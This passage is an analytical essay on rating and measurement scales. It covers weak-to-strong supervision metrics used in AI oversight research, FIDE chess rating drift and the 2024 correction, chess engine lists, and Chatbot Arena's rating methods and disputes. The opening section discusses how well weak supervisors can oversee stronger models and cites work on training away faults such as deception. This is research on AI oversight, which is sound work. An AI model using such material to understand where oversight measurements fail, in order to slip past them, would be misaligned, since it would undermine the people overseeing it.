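A benchmark that gave useful shares for one generation of models can therefore give almost random ones for the next, even when the questions stay the same. Wen and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing a pair of models with a substantial performance gap.

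Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, report shares above 100%. They trained large models on small models' solutions to mathematics problems, keeping only the most consistent answers. They then had the large model answer the discarded questions and added its consistent answers to the training data. With DeepSeek models on a 500-question test, the share was 126.8%. The published percentages imply that the supervisor solved 57 problems, the ceiling model 98 and the student 109, so the student gained 52 problems over the supervisor, compared with a gap of 41.

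A lead of eleven problems over the ceiling model could easily be chance. But three of the four combinations of models and tests recovered more than 100% of the gap, so there is probably another cause as well. The "ceiling" is the score from one way of training on correct labels, and a different way of training can beat it. When Burns and colleagues added a training step that also improved the model trained on correct labels, they used that model's higher score as the ceiling. Without that correction, part of what looks like better supervision may be better training.

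Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, use a perfect score as the ceiling, so it doesn't depend on any training run. Their "closed fraction" measures how far training moves a model from its original score towards a perfect one on tests for faults such as deception. This ceiling stays the same from year to year, though models may be unable to reach it. Using it would lower the two shares in Lang and colleagues' results from 46% and 45% to 37% and 27%.

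### The same share of different gaps

If a supervisor scores 90%, its student scores 94% and the ceiling is 95%, the student has recovered 80% of the gap and falls one point short of the ceiling. If the supervisor scores 55% and the student 87%, with the same ceiling, the share is again 80%, but the student falls eight points short and makes more than twice as many mistakes as the first student.

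The share of the gap recovered can rise while supervision falls further behind. If the gap is 10 points in one generation and the student recovers half of it, 5 points remain unrecovered. If the gap is 40 points in the next generation and the student recovers 80%, 8 points remain unrecovered. Someone who tracks only the share would report a large improvement.

We also can't infer the size of the gap from the share recovered. In the 2023 experiments, with the same supervisor, larger students recovered a larger share on the language tasks and a smaller share on chess. A falling share might therefore come from a wider gap, a different kind of task or a worse training method. Tracking oversight over several model generations requires the three scores themselves and a measure of the capability gap, such as a rating difference on a stable scale.

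### The need for correct labels

Burns and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that correct labels won't be available for superhuman tasks that people cannot evaluate. Computing the share of the gap recovered requires these labels, both to train the ceiling model and to score all three models. In the experiments, the researchers have the labels and only the weak supervisor lacks them. Where the real overseer can't judge the answers, researchers can't train the ceiling model or score the student, so they can't compute the share.

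The best method that the Claude agents found recovered 97% of the gap on chat preferences but 47% on coding. The share differed this much even between tasks that people can check, so a developer who measures it on tasks with known answers has reason to doubt that it carries over to tasks without them.

*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) proves that developers cannot, in general, infer the share of the gap recovered from the models' outputs alone. The proof covers students whose predictions depend linearly on the training labels. It constructs two cases with the same inputs, supervisors' labels and trained students but different correct answers, so no procedure can tell them apart without correct labels. In the first case, a supervisor's squared error is 3.25 and its student's is 4.25, so the student is less accurate than its supervisor. In the second, the errors are 11.25 and 8.25.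 The ceiling model's error is 1 in both cases, which gives shares of −44% and 29%.

The width of the gap also doesn't determine whether the student outperforms its supervisors. In another of Li and Cai's examples, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in both cases, but the student's is 3 in one and 6 in the other, depending on whether the student can learn the supervisors' largest errors. Li and Cai also show that correct labels for a sample of questions can resolve the uncertainty, and that the number needed depends on how much uncertainty the unlabelled data leave, not on the size of the student's internal representation. Such a sample would be hard to get for a task that nobody can judge.

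## Rating drift in international chess and the 2024 correction

FIDE, the international chess federation, has tried to keep its rating scale stable since it adopted Elo's system in 1970. According to *FIDE Ratings Revisited* (2025), its first list, from 1971, had only about 600 players and a minimum rating of 2,200. FIDE later lowered the minimum in stages to 1,000, and hundreds of thousands of amateurs joined. By 2023, the actual difference in strength between two amateurs was only about 60% of what their ratings implied, and in March 2024 FIDE changed some 350,000 ratings in one day to correct this.

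### The update rule

Engels and colleagues fitted all their ratings at once to a finished table of results. FIDE updates its ratings as new games come in, using the rule

R′ = R + K(S − E)

R is the player's old rating and R′ is the new one. S is the score in the game (1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw, 0 for a loss), and E is the expected score from the Elo formula. K sets how far one game can move a rating. It is 40 for new players and for most players under 18, 20 for other players below 2,400, and 10 above that.

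Suppose a player rated 1,600 beats one rated 1,800, and both have a K of 20. The winner's expected score was 0.24, so the winner gains 20 × (1 − 0.24) = 15.2 points and moves to 1,615.2. The loser's expected score was 0.76, so the loser drops 20 × 0.76 = 15.2 points to 1,784.8. A draw would have moved 5.2 points from the stronger player to the weaker one. (FIDE takes E from a printed table that differs slightly from the formula. For a 400-point lead it gives 92% instead of 91%.)

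If the ratings are right, a player's scores average out to the expected score E, and the rating fluctuates around the correct level. But FIDE has to calculate E from the listed ratings, so if these are wrong for a whole group of players, the same rule moves points steadily in one direction.

### How a pool drifts

Chess players call it deflation when a given rating represents more skill than it used to, and inflation when it represents less.

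Suppose a teenager is rated 1,400 but already plays at 1,800 strength. An adult correctly rated 1,800, with a K of 20, should average 0.91 points per game against a true 1,400 player, but averages only 0.5 against this teenager. The adult therefore loses about 8.2 rating points per game on average, even though FIDE's calculation is correct. After one such game, the adult is rated about 1,792 but still plays at 1,800 strength, and so will take slightly too many rating points from the next opponent.

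Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist who investigates cheating in chess, gives an example of an outdated rating in *Should These Quantities Be Linear?* (2023). In July 2023 the Indian player Velpula Sarayu was rated 1,845, but Regan estimated her real strength at about 2,400. Her rating was badly out of date because the pandemic had stopped official tournaments in India while she kept improving. Each master who played her could expect to end up about 5 rating points lower than if her rating had been accurate, and a master who met a dozen such opponents could lose 50 or more.

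When both players have the same K, one player's gain is the other's loss, so the total number of points changes only when somebody joins or leaves. A player who joins at 1,400, improves to 1,900 and then retires takes 500 points away from the people who are still playing. A player who joins with too high a rating, loses points and then leaves gives those points to the remaining players. Ratings hold steady only if these effects balance.

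Differences in K also change the total. If the underrated teenager has a K of 40, the teenager gains 16.4 points per game while the adult loses 8.2, so each game creates 8.2 points. The teenager reaches the right rating sooner, but the adult still loses points. The higher K also adds no points when two improving juniors play each other, because they have the same K and one gains what the other loses. The Scottish chess federation's old remedy is to add points to a junior's rating before calculating the opponent's expected score, so two juniors with equal ratings both gain points if they draw.

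FIDE's lower minimum let in many more players with very low first ratings. Jeff Sonas, a statistician who has advised FIDE for over two decades, considers the formula for these first ratings the main cause of deflation. *Compression and Calculation Improvements* (Sonas, 2024) shows that 46% of new players from 2010 to 2013 started between 1,600 and 1,899. Those who started too low roughly balanced those who started too high. From 2015 the most common first ratings were between 1,000 and 1,199, and players who started there gained points fastest in their first 15 games. New players were taking points from established players every month.

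Under the 400-point rule, FIDE treats any larger rating difference as 400 points. A favourite's expected score is therefore never above 92%, and a win always earns at least 0.08 × K, or 0.8 points for a grandmaster with a K of 10. In 2010 and 2011, players rated 2,400 or more scored over 95% in the games that the rule affected, so they gained about 0.3 points per game on average by playing much weaker opponents. By 2022 and 2023 they were scoring 92.1% and the advantage had gone. Favourites rated below 2,400 had never scored more than 92%.

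FIDE nevertheless tightened the rule in January 2022, so that a favourite could use the cap only once per tournament. Smerdon (2023), in *Repairing the FIDE Standard Elo rating system*, calculates that this lowered the ratings of about 24,000 players by an average of 3.2 points. The most active professionals lost far more, including one grandmaster who lost 24 points over 53 games.

### Measuring the stretch

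The basic check compares favourites' expected scores with their actual scores. In five years of games at normal time limits, players with a 200-point rating lead should have scored 76%, but Sonas found they scored 68%. By the Elo formula, 68% corresponds to a lead of only about 131 points.

A more innocent explanation for such a shortfall is that juniors are often better than their ratings and older players are often worse, which alone would make underdogs do well. After the grandmaster Bartlomiej Macieja raised this, Sonas (2023), in *Compression and Calculation Improvements*, repeated the analysis using only games in which both players were between 20 and 38. In the games from 2015 to 2021, players of these ages had scored 55.2% in total, exactly as expected.

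Ratings were still stretched in 2022 and 2023. Players rated below 2,000 who faced opponents from the next 200-point band up were 188 to 196 points behind on average, so they should have scored about 25%. They scored 34%, which corresponds to a deficit of 117 points. The rating gap would have had to shrink by about 40% to match these results.

Sonas then counted how many 200-point steps of real strength separated players rated 2,000 from players rated 1,000. A player 200 points weaker than an opponent should score 24%. The players who scored 24% against opponents rated 2,000 were rated about 1,700, and those who scored 24% against players rated 1,700 were rated about 1,390. One more step led to about 1,000, though Sonas had to extrapolate somewhat to get this last figure. The 1,000 rating points therefore covered three steps instead of five, or 600 points of real strength.

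Ratings above 2,000 were much closer to correct. If we assume the 400 points from 2,000 to 2,400 were accurate, players rated 1,000 to 2,400 spanned about 1,000 points of real strength instead of 1,400. The true span is probably a little smaller, because Sonas found some stretch among the stronger players as well.

The weakest players sank by about 400 points relative to those rated 2,000, because points were lost at the bottom of the list and the effect spread upwards slowly. Sonas came to prefer the term "downward expansion" to "deflation", which is misleading because it suggests an equal loss for everyone, and that would have left every gap unchanged. Below 2,000, a gap of 400 points represented about 240 points of real strength, while above 2,000 it represented nearly 400, so no single conversion factor could have corrected the whole list.

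The amount of real strength that a rating point represented also kept changing. Another of Sonas's methods held the ratings above 2,000 fixed and searched for the adjustments that made everyone else's results fit. It gave a compression of 32% for games from 2019 to 2021 and about 38% for games from January 2022 to March 2023. If two amateurs had stayed 240 points apart in real strength, their published ratings would have differed by about 353 points in the earlier period and 385 in the later one, and anyone following those ratings would have concluded that the gap was growing.

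### The March 2024 correction

On 1 March 2024 FIDE added

0.40 × (2000 − rating)

to the rating of every player below 2,000. This is the same as multiplying the old rating by 0.6 and adding 800, so it changed both the origin and the unit. A player at 1,000 gained 400 points and moved to 1,400. A player at 1,400 gained 240 and moved to 1,640. The gap between them shrank from 400 points to 240, and the weaker player's predicted score rose from 9.1% to 20.1%. In the games that Sonas had collected, players rated near 1,000 had actually scored 19% against players rated near 1,400, so the new gap was close to the truth.

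What happened to a gap depended on where the two players stood:

| Old ratings | New ratings | Old gap | New gap | Weaker player's predicted score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 and 1,400 | 1,400 and 1,640 | 400 | 240 | 9.1%, then 20.1% |
| 1,800 and 2,200 | 1,880 and 2,200 | 400 | 320 | 9.1%, then 13.7% |
| 2,100 and 2,500 | 2,100 and 2,500 | 400 | 400 | 9.1%, then 9.1% |

Rating gaps from February and March 2024 can't be compared without a conversion, which is easy because FIDE published the formula. There was no formula for the gradual stretching of rating gaps over the previous decade, and measuring it required an analysis of millions of games.

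FIDE also changed the rules to slow new drift. It raised the minimum rating to 1,400 and restored the 400-point rule for all games. A new player's first rating now includes two imaginary draws against opponents rated 1,800, which pulls extreme first ratings towards the middle. This combines a few real results with a prior guess that the newcomer is an average player.

Sonas estimated that the list was short of about 110 million points, but the correction deliberately added only about 70 million. It left ratings above 2,000 unchanged, partly to avoid interfering with chess titles, which depend on reaching fixed ratings. Some grandmasters feared that so many new points would cause inflation at the top. To test this, Sonas replayed the real games from 2017 onwards as if FIDE had made the correction at the start of that year. By January 2023, the number of players rated 2,600 or more had risen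 by one in the simulation, but had fallen by 42 without the correction.

### Milvang's objections

Otto Milvang, a Norwegian arbiter and member of FIDE's Technical Commission, wrote a critique of over 12 pages. According to *FIDE Adjusts Ratings For 350,000 Players In Major Change*, by the Chess.com journalist TarjeiJS, his main complaint was that FIDE had corrected past deflation without preventing more. Talented young players would continue to take rating points from established ones. Milvang also wanted to abolish the minimum rating, because it divides players into rated and unrated and makes ratings just above the minimum unreliable.

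Sonas's final report defends the 1,400 minimum. In his simulations, deflation returned quickly if the range below 1,400 stayed open. The new minimum also excludes hardly anyone the old one admitted, since a player who would have entered at 1,000 now enters at 1,400. But Sonas largely concedes the point about young players. The correction was a one-time repair, and juniors with a K of 40 will still mostly play each other without adding points to the pool. He writes that FIDE may eventually need something like the Scottish system.

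Milvang's other objection is harder to answer. Most players rarely compete abroad, so each country's ratings can drift separately. The average rating was 1,803 in Germany and 1,298 in India, and Milvang argued that nobody could say how much of this difference was real. The correction can't help, because it gives players with the same old rating the same new one. If an Indian player at 1,600 was stronger than a German player at 1,600, both moved to 1,760 and the error remained. The two countries' ratings behave like scales with different zero points, so the gap between an Indian player's rating and a German player's includes the difference between those zero points.

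### The evidence since the correction

The first independent check, *FIDE rating changes* (2024), covers the seven months to October 2024, when the list had nearly half a million players. It finds mild deflation, with the average rating of players aged 20 to 38 down by 3 points. More worryingly, new players entered slightly lower than before, despite the two imaginary draws. They started at 1,571 on average, compared with 1,599 for new players in 2023 (1,331 before applying the correction formula). The two groups may differ in other ways, and seven months is a short time.

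*FIDE Ratings Revisited*, a follow-up from 2025, reports that the average rating fell by about one point a month between March 2024 and June 2025, and that players were accumulating at the 1,400 minimum. It treats this as proof that deflation has continued, but a falling average is weak evidence. About 3,500 new players joined each month. If they started about 140 points below the average, they would lower it by about a point a month even if every existing rating stayed correct. Repeating Sonas's comparison of expected and actual scores on games played since March 2024 would be a much better test.

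The evidence that ratings drift separately in different countries is stronger. Both articles compare FIDE's ratings with the Universal Rating System, which Sonas helped to create and which uses six years of results at all time limits. By this measure, players from Sri Lanka, India, Vietnam and Uzbekistan are among the most underrated. Several of these countries also have the lowest first ratings. The share of young players in a country explains much of the pattern, which fits the idea that improving juniors take rating points from the players they face.

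### The 2025 rule for top players

In October 2025, FIDE removed the 400-point cap for players rated 2,650 or more, about 70 players. Its chief executive, Emil Sutovsky, said the change was meant to stop "farming", in which a top player collects points from weak opponents. Hikaru Nakamura had just gained nine points from 11 wins in small American tournaments while trying to qualify by rating for the Candidates, the tournament that selects the world champion's challenger.

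Friedel (2025), in *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule*, quotes Sonas's calculation of the effect. Players rated 2,600 to 2,799 score about 96.5% against opponents below 2,000, or roughly 12.5 points in 13 games. With the cap, their expected score is about 12, so with a K of 10 they gain 5 rating points. Without the cap, a player with a 750-point rating lead is expected to win all 13 games, so they lose 5 rating points for the same results. A grandmaster rated just below 2,650 therefore gains rating points from a normal performance, while one rated just above it loses them.

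The cap still applies to the amateurs in these games because they are rated below 2,650. Their expected score is 8% per game, or 1.04 in all, but they score 0.5, so with a K of 20 they lose about 11 points between them. Both sides now lose points on average, although nobody has played worse than usual.

The change affects so few players that it will barely alter the pool as a whole, but it shows how easily a rule can change what ratings mean. It was the fourth wording of the 400-point rule in four years, and Sutovsky acknowledged that FIDE had run no simulations, according to TarjeiJS in *FIDE Faces Backlash After Rule Changes, Accused Of 'Stealing' Rating Points*. The incentive behind the dispute has since gone, because FIDE has dropped the rating place for the next Candidates, as ChessBase's *Qualification paths for 2028 Candidates* (2026) reports.

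### Rating players by their moves

All these analyses use the results of games between members of the pool. If everyone improved at the same rate, those results would not reveal the change. Regan avoids this problem by looking at the moves instead. He has a strong chess program examine each position, then records how often the player chose the move the program rated best and how much value the player's other moves lost. He uses games from 2010 to 2019 to work out how these measures relate to ratings, which lets him convert a set of moves into a rating without knowing who won.

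In an interview in *Will it become fair enough?*, Regan told Krunic (2024) that by this measure FIDE ratings had stayed remarkably stable until about ten years earlier. He found no large inflation, although many players believed that top ratings had become inflated.

His measures also support Sonas's correction. One counts how often a player chooses one of the program's top three moves, provided that the move is at most half a pawn worse than the best. Plotted against ratings, this frequency forms two straight lines that meet very close to 2,000. If we extend the upper line downwards, players rated 1,000 should be rated about 1,335. Sonas had arrived at 1,400 from results alone.

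This agreement is impressive, but it depends on the assumption that the quality of moves should rise in a straight line with strength. Regan himself is unsure of this, and without it the kink doesn't show that ratings were stretched. The simplest measure of quality is how often a player chooses the program's top move, and the straight line predicts that a player would do so every time at a rating of about 5,400. But the best programs agree with one another on only 75% to 80% of moves, so a perfect match can't be the right standard for perfect play.

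Regan's analysis also has practical limits. His full model takes its scale from the ratings of 2010 to 2019, so it carries over any stretch already in them. He has little data on players below 1,500 and few recorded games from India, where ratings lag the most. He guesses that top players' ratings have deflated by 25 to 50 points since the pandemic, but this is hard to confirm because ratings are naturally uncertain by about that much.

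Unlike an Elo rating, which compares players with their contemporaries, the method measures the quality of their moves. Sonas's historical ratings put the nineteenth-century players Paul Morphy and Wilhelm Steinitz well over 2,700, level with today's champions, but Regan's ratings for sets of their games are below 2,500. Morphy and Steinitz were far ahead of their contemporaries, but modern players know much more about chess and choose better moves.

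## Fixed reference players in chess engine lists and Chatbot Arena

No one can match Paul Morphy, who died in 1884, against today's grandmasters, but anyone with an old computer can match a chess program from 1999 against one from 2026. On the same machine with the same settings, the old program plays as well as it ever did. A language model's performance is just as repeatable as long as someone keeps its weights.

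Hobbyists who rate chess engines have long used players that don't change as reference points. Chatbot Arena, the source of Engels and colleagues' general ratings, sets its scale by giving an old language model a fixed rating. Fixing one player's rating sets the origin of the scale, but not the size of a rating point.

### The Swedish engine list

Volunteers at the Swedish chess computer association (SSDF), which dates from 1984, play engines against one another at slow time limits and rate each program together with the computer it runs on. Since games between computers give only relative ratings, SSDF also arranged several hundred tournament games against people and used them to set the level of the list. Laight (1999), in *Chess Tiger*, quotes SSDF's account of this method. SSDF was firmly confident in the ratings but admitted that meaningful games against people were getting harder to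 arrange as programs improved.

SSDF's ratings repeatedly turned out to be too high. According to the Chessprogramming Wiki, SSDF lowered all its ratings by 49 points and then another 23 in 1985, by about 20 in 1986, 3 in 1987, 18 in 1988 and 70 in 1989. In August 2000 it subtracted another 100 because the top engines' ratings were too high compared with people's. These cuts total roughly 280 points. Comparing an old engine's rating from July 2000 with a new engine's from August would have understated the gap by 100 points.

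Subtracting a constant may also have been the wrong correction. Tomic (2000), in *How Should SSDF Recalibrate*, argued that the best programs' ratings were too high and the weakest programs' too low, so the list exaggerated the differences between them. Tomic attributed this to the programs all playing in much the same way. When two players have the same strengths and weaknesses, the one that calculates slightly further wins very consistently. The same advantage counts for less against people, who differ from one another in many more ways.

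Tomic suggested replacing the 400 in the Elo formula with a number between 200 and 300 for games between computers. With 250, two programs 400 points apart would be 250 apart on the human scale. ChessBase's *Computers vs computers and humans* reports a similar pattern in games against people. The strongest computers scored less than expected against much lower-rated opponents and more than expected against players rated above 2,600, so their results depended less on the opponent's rating than the formula predicts.

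Frozen engines were still useful within the computer pool. In September 1999, Hiarcs 7.32 on a 450 MHz computer was about 35 rating points behind the leaders. By July 2002 it was 124 points behind on the same hardware, according to ChessBase's *Fritz tops the computer lists again* (2002). Hiarcs hadn't become weaker, so the gap grew because the leading engines were stronger, assuming a point still represented the same difference in strength.

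### Pinning one engine

The maintainers of SCCT, another engine list, fix Shredder 13's rating at 3,275 and fit the other ratings relative to it. On one of their lists, Stockfish 13 is rated 3,604, 329 points higher. In the conversion Aθ + B, fixing one engine's rating determines B but not A.

If SCCT repeated the tournament with less thinking time and Stockfish won more often, the new fit might put Stockfish at 3,680. Shredder would still be at 3,275, so the gap would grow from 329 points to 405 even though neither program had changed. Fixing a second engine's rating as well would prevent this, but it would correct the other gaps only if the new conditions had stretched them all by the same factor.

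The computer has to stay the same too. In *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023), one version of the engine Arasan is rated 3,524 on a newer machine, based on 160 games, and 3,439 on an older one, based on 361. CCRL, another group of testers, puts the error margin at about 40 points after 200 games, so the 85-point difference is probably real, but its exact size is uncertain.

### Draws and thinking time

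Good engines draw a lot, which limits how far apart their ratings can be. If the weaker engine can always secure draws in a share d of its games, the stronger one scores at most 1 − d/2. The largest possible rating gap is then

400 × log₁₀((2 − d)/d)

If 20% of games are guaranteed draws, the rating gap between two engines can't exceed 382 points, even if the stronger engine plays perfectly. The limit drops to 191 points if 50% of games are guaranteed draws, and to 70 points if 80% are.

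The starting position affects how many games are drawn, and therefore the measured gap between engines. In De Billoëz's discussion thread *Real engine ELO* (2026), the engine tester John Kominek describes games from 324 starting positions in which the pieces behind the pawns are rearranged. For each position, Kominek compared ten top engines with twelve weaker ones. The average gap between the two groups was 245 points from one position, where 52% of games were draws, and 84 points from another, where 81% were. The normal starting position was the third worst of the 324 at separating the groups.

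More thinking time has a similar effect, because engines make fewer mistakes and their ratings bunch together. Stockfish 17.1 is rated nearly 3,800 on CCRL's fast list and about 3,600 on its slower one. De Billoëz concluded that one of the lists must be wrong. Kominek replied that no games connect the two lists, so each can be accurate for its own pool of engines.

Kominek also objects to calling this inflation. FIDE rating points pass from player to player as people improve, but engine testers fit all their ratings at once, and the engines they rate don't improve. "Compression" and "dilation" are better words because they describe a change in the rating unit.

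### When the reference loses almost every game

A frozen engine also measures its opponents less precisely as they improve. In results published with ChessBase's *The first chess program to break 2800*, Shredder 7.04 beat Crafty 18.12, which ran on a slower computer, by 43.5 to 3.5. That score implies a rating gap of 438 points. The gap would have been 413 if Crafty had scored half a point more, and 466 if it had scored half a point less. In an even match of the same length, half a point changes the estimate by only about 7 points.

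If there are no draws and the reference wins a share p of n games, the standard error of the gap is about

174 / √(n × p × (1 − p))

An even match of 1,000 games gives a standard error of 11 points. The number of games needed for the same precision rises quickly with the gap:

| Reference engine's share of wins | Gap in points | Games needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1,000 |
| 10% | 382 | 2,800 |
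| 1% | 798 | 25,000 |
| 0.1% | 1,200 | 250,000 |

Testers can get round this with a chain of intermediate engines. Three steps of 400 points each would measure a 1,200-point gap with the same precision in about 27,000 games. SSDF did something similar when it bought new computers, playing them against the old ones to keep the list continuous. But a chain works only if the gaps add up, so that if engine B is 400 points above engine A, and engine C is 400 above B, then C is 800 above A.

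A January 2023 experiment by Kominek shows how badly this can fail. Kominek fixed the rating of an engine called Gaviota 1.0 and varied how many positions each version of Stockfish could examine per move. Up to about 262,000 positions, different versions played one another. Above that, each version played only copies of itself with larger or smaller limits. The ratings of Stockfish 10 and 11 climbed past 4,000, while those of versions 12 to 15.1 levelled off at around 3,600. Yet Kominek has no doubt that Stockfish 15.1 would easily beat Stockfish 10 in a direct match at the highest limits.

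The newer versions evaluate positions with a neural network and had learned to draw every game from some of the starting positions. A copy with more thinking time therefore gained few points against a copy with less, while the older versions still found mistakes to exploit. The pinned engine did not correct the error, which lay in the steps far above it. Kominek's remedy is to play many games between different versions at every level.

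### From votes to ratings

On Chatbot Arena, a user types a question, reads answers from two anonymous language models and votes for the better one. Users learn the models' names only after voting (*Chatbot Arena*, 2024). The research group LMSYS launched the site in 2023, and it has since become a company, first called LMArena and now Arena.

Chatbot Arena first updated ratings after every vote, using a rule like FIDE's, so the ratings depended on the order of the votes. *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (bryanyzhu, 2024) describes how many ratings shifted substantially when the operators processed the same votes in reverse order. FIDE needs such a rule because people's strength changes, but a model's strength should stay the same after training. LMSYS therefore switched to fitting all the votes at once in December 2023.

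The new method, the Bradley–Terry model, uses the Elo formula. It fits the ratings as Engels and colleagues did, counting a tie as half a win for each side. If one model gets 60 votes, the other gets 30 and there are 10 ties, the first scores 65% and is 107 points ahead. The fit can also compare models that were never paired. If A scores 64% against B, and B scores 64% against C, each gap is 100 points, so A is 200 points ahead of C and should score 76% against it.

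The operators also have to choose a zero point. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil) describes multiplying the fitted strengths by 400 and adding 1,000 as "purely cosmetic". The arena's code then shifts the whole list so that one reference model has a fixed rating. The first reference was Meta's LLaMA-13B, fixed at 800, although its rating on LMSYS's first list, in *Chatbot Arena* (2023), was 932. The current reference is Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, fixed at 1,114.

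As with Shredder, the gaps between models can still change when one model's rating is fixed. Mixtral 8x7B is rated 1,114 on two arena lists calculated from different sets of votes, but Mixtral 8x22B is 64 points higher on one list and 38 points higher on the other. That 26-point difference is too large to be chance.

A similar comparison is possible for newer models. In an example published with *Arena-Rank*, the code behind LMArena's current lists, Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 1,124 with no reference model. On LMArena's public list from autumn 2025, it scores 1,462. Most of that difference comes from the choice of zero point. But Gemini's lead over a version of GPT-4o also differs, at 46 points in the example and 14 on the public list, and the zero point can't explain that because changing it shifts every score equally.

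One likely reason is style adjustment. Voters tend to prefer long, heavily formatted answers, so the public list adds a term for style to the fit:

predicted lead = rating of A − rating of B + c × (style of A − style of B)

The fit estimates c from the votes. If a model leads by 50 points and its longer answers account for 30 of them, the adjustment reduces its lead to 20. Each model gains or loses a different amount depending on how it writes, so no single formula converts an unadjusted list into an adjusted one.

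### Changes in voters and prompts

If 90% of careful voters prefer a strong model to Mixtral, their votes put it 382 points ahead. If a fifth of all votes are random clicks, the strong model wins only 82% of all votes and its lead falls to 263 points. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records a filter, added in September 2025, that removes votes from users with statistically abnormal voting patterns. If such a filter caught every random vote, the lead would return to 382 points while Mixtral's rating stayed at 1,114.

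Ties have a similar effect. Since May 2026 the lists have also counted votes from ordinary chats with a single model. Arena turns a tenth of these chats into comparisons between two random models and discards the comparison if the user skips the vote, so these votes contain no ties. If 45% of users prefer one model, 25% prefer the other and 30% can't decide, the gap is 70 points when the undecided count as ties and 102 when they are left out. The new votes are only part of the total, so the actual increase would be smaller.

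These chats also have longer and harder prompts, with more coding. Arena found that voters in them favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had answered earlier in the chat, so it added a correction for each bias to the fit. Harder prompts can also widen the gaps between models. An "Expert" list, based on the 5.5% of prompts that need the deepest reasoning, separates models more sharply than a list based on the hardest third.

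The mix of prompts had been changing long before this. In an audit of the arena, Singh, Nan and colleagues found that prompts in languages other than English grew from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Russian alone went from 1% to 15.7% by December 2024, so a model that is good at Russian would have risen on the list without changing.

Voters may also miss differences that matter. In autumn 2025, many leading models were within 20 points of one another on LMArena's list, and a 20-point lead means winning about 53% of the votes. Such close results, like draws in chess, could mean the models are equally good or the contest is too easy to separate them.

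### Retired models

A frozen model can be used to correct for new voters and prompts only if users keep comparing it with other models. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues combined several sources covering two million votes, 243 public models and 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that the operators had stopped or nearly stopped showing 205 of the models to users, but had officially listed only 47 as retired. Retirement affected 89% of fully open-source models and 87.8% of models with downloadable weights, compared with 80% of proprietary ones.

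Chatbot Arena keeps old votes when it calculates ratings, so a retired model still has a rating, but that rating reflects the prompts people submitted while the model was active. Singh and colleagues illustrated the problem with four invented models and two kinds of task, where most votes came from one task in the first half and from the other in the second. When they removed one model halfway through, the order of all four changed.

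In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, model B beats model D 90% of the time on the first task but only 20% on the second. If they met equally often on both tasks, B would win 55% of the time and lead by 35 points. If D retired after playing only the first task, B would lead by 382 points. The researchers chose these extreme win rates themselves, so the simulation shows that retirement can distort the list but doesn't measure how much it has.

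Retiring models also leaves fewer direct comparisons between old and new ones. If an overseer left the arena before the newest system arrived, the estimated gap between them depends entirely on comparisons with the models in between. Three independent steps with a standard error of 5 points each give a combined standard error of about 9, which is tolerable. Systematic errors grow faster, so if changing prompts add 15 points to each step, the total error is 45 points, and more votes won't reduce it.

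The fit has a unique, finite answer only if, however we divide the models into two groups, each group has at least one win against the other. If no new model were ever compared with an old one, the votes would be consistent with any rating gap between the two groups.

### Private tests and the operators' reply

Besides the 27 private Meta models already mentioned, Singh and colleagues counted ten from Google between January and March 2025. In one simulation, testing 20 variants and publishing only the best raised the score by about 50 points, although a summary in the same paper gives a gain of 100 points from only ten variants.

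Singh and colleagues also tested this on the real site. They entered two identical copies of a small model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. Several of the paper's contributors work at Cohere, which made these models and competes on the arena.

Arena's operators dispute much of this. They correctly note that the two copies' error margins overlap; a 17-point difference is well within the noise. They also say that the simulation used an arbitrary spread between variants, and that the real advantage is about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each and disappears as new votes come in.

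A rough calculation explains most of the disagreement. With 3,000 votes, a rating has a standard error of 5 or 6 points. The top rating among 50 equally good variants is on average 2.25 standard errors too high, or roughly 11 to 14 points, so the operators' figure is about what luck alone would produce. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants would require the scores to have a standard deviation of about 27 points, and most of that spread would have to come from real differences in how much voters like the variants. New votes would remove the part of a gain that came from luck, but not the part that came from real preferences.

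That preference may not reflect capability. When Meta entered a special version of Llama 4 in April 2025, the operators said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the model for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Access to the arena's data could have a larger effect than private testing. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model three times, taking 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples from the arena. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 arena prompts, the three versions had win rates of 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% against a fixed Llama model. The rise from the first to the last equals about 204 points by the Elo formula. On the knowledge test MMLU, the score fell slightly, from 66.5% to 65.9%.

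The operators object that Arena-Hard uses an AI judge instead of human votes, which is a fair reason not to expect a gain of exactly 204 points on the live site. The experiment still shows that a model can improve a lot on arena-style prompts without becoming more knowledgeable. The two sides are closer on data shares than their exchange suggests. The operators put open models' share at 40.9%, and Singh and colleagues' estimates for models with downloadable weights and fully open-source models add up to 38.6%.

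### The arena in 2026

The dispute did little harm to the arena's standing. LMArena announced a $150 million investment in January 2026, and a month later Arena reported a total of more than five million votes. That autumn it was still adding the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

Arena has improved several of its rules. Under its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), Arena will publish a list of all retired models. Developers may still test several variants privately, but a model tested this way gets a "preliminary" score until enough new votes arrive after its release. Since July 2025, when fitting the ratings, Arena has also given less weight to votes involving models that appear often, so that popular models don't dominate. This reweighting would affect only the precision of the ratings if the Bradley–Terry formula were exactly right, but because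 prompts and voters vary, it can also change the gaps between ratings.

Arena now gives each model a range of possible ranks, based on the error margins of all the models. This makes it clearer when two models are too close to separate, but the margins cover only the randomness of the votes, not any change in what a rating point means.

Arena has also begun to rank models by their behaviour in longer tasks, and it has already changed how it calculates some of those scores. In September 2026 it redefined its score for how well a model follows corrections, because the old version gave no credit to models that needed fewer corrections. In October it replaced a measure of recovery from command-line errors with a count of the errors. Many models' scores shifted. Arena promises in its changelog to publish recalculated scores for earlier dates, which would let researchers compare old and new models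 using the same definitions.

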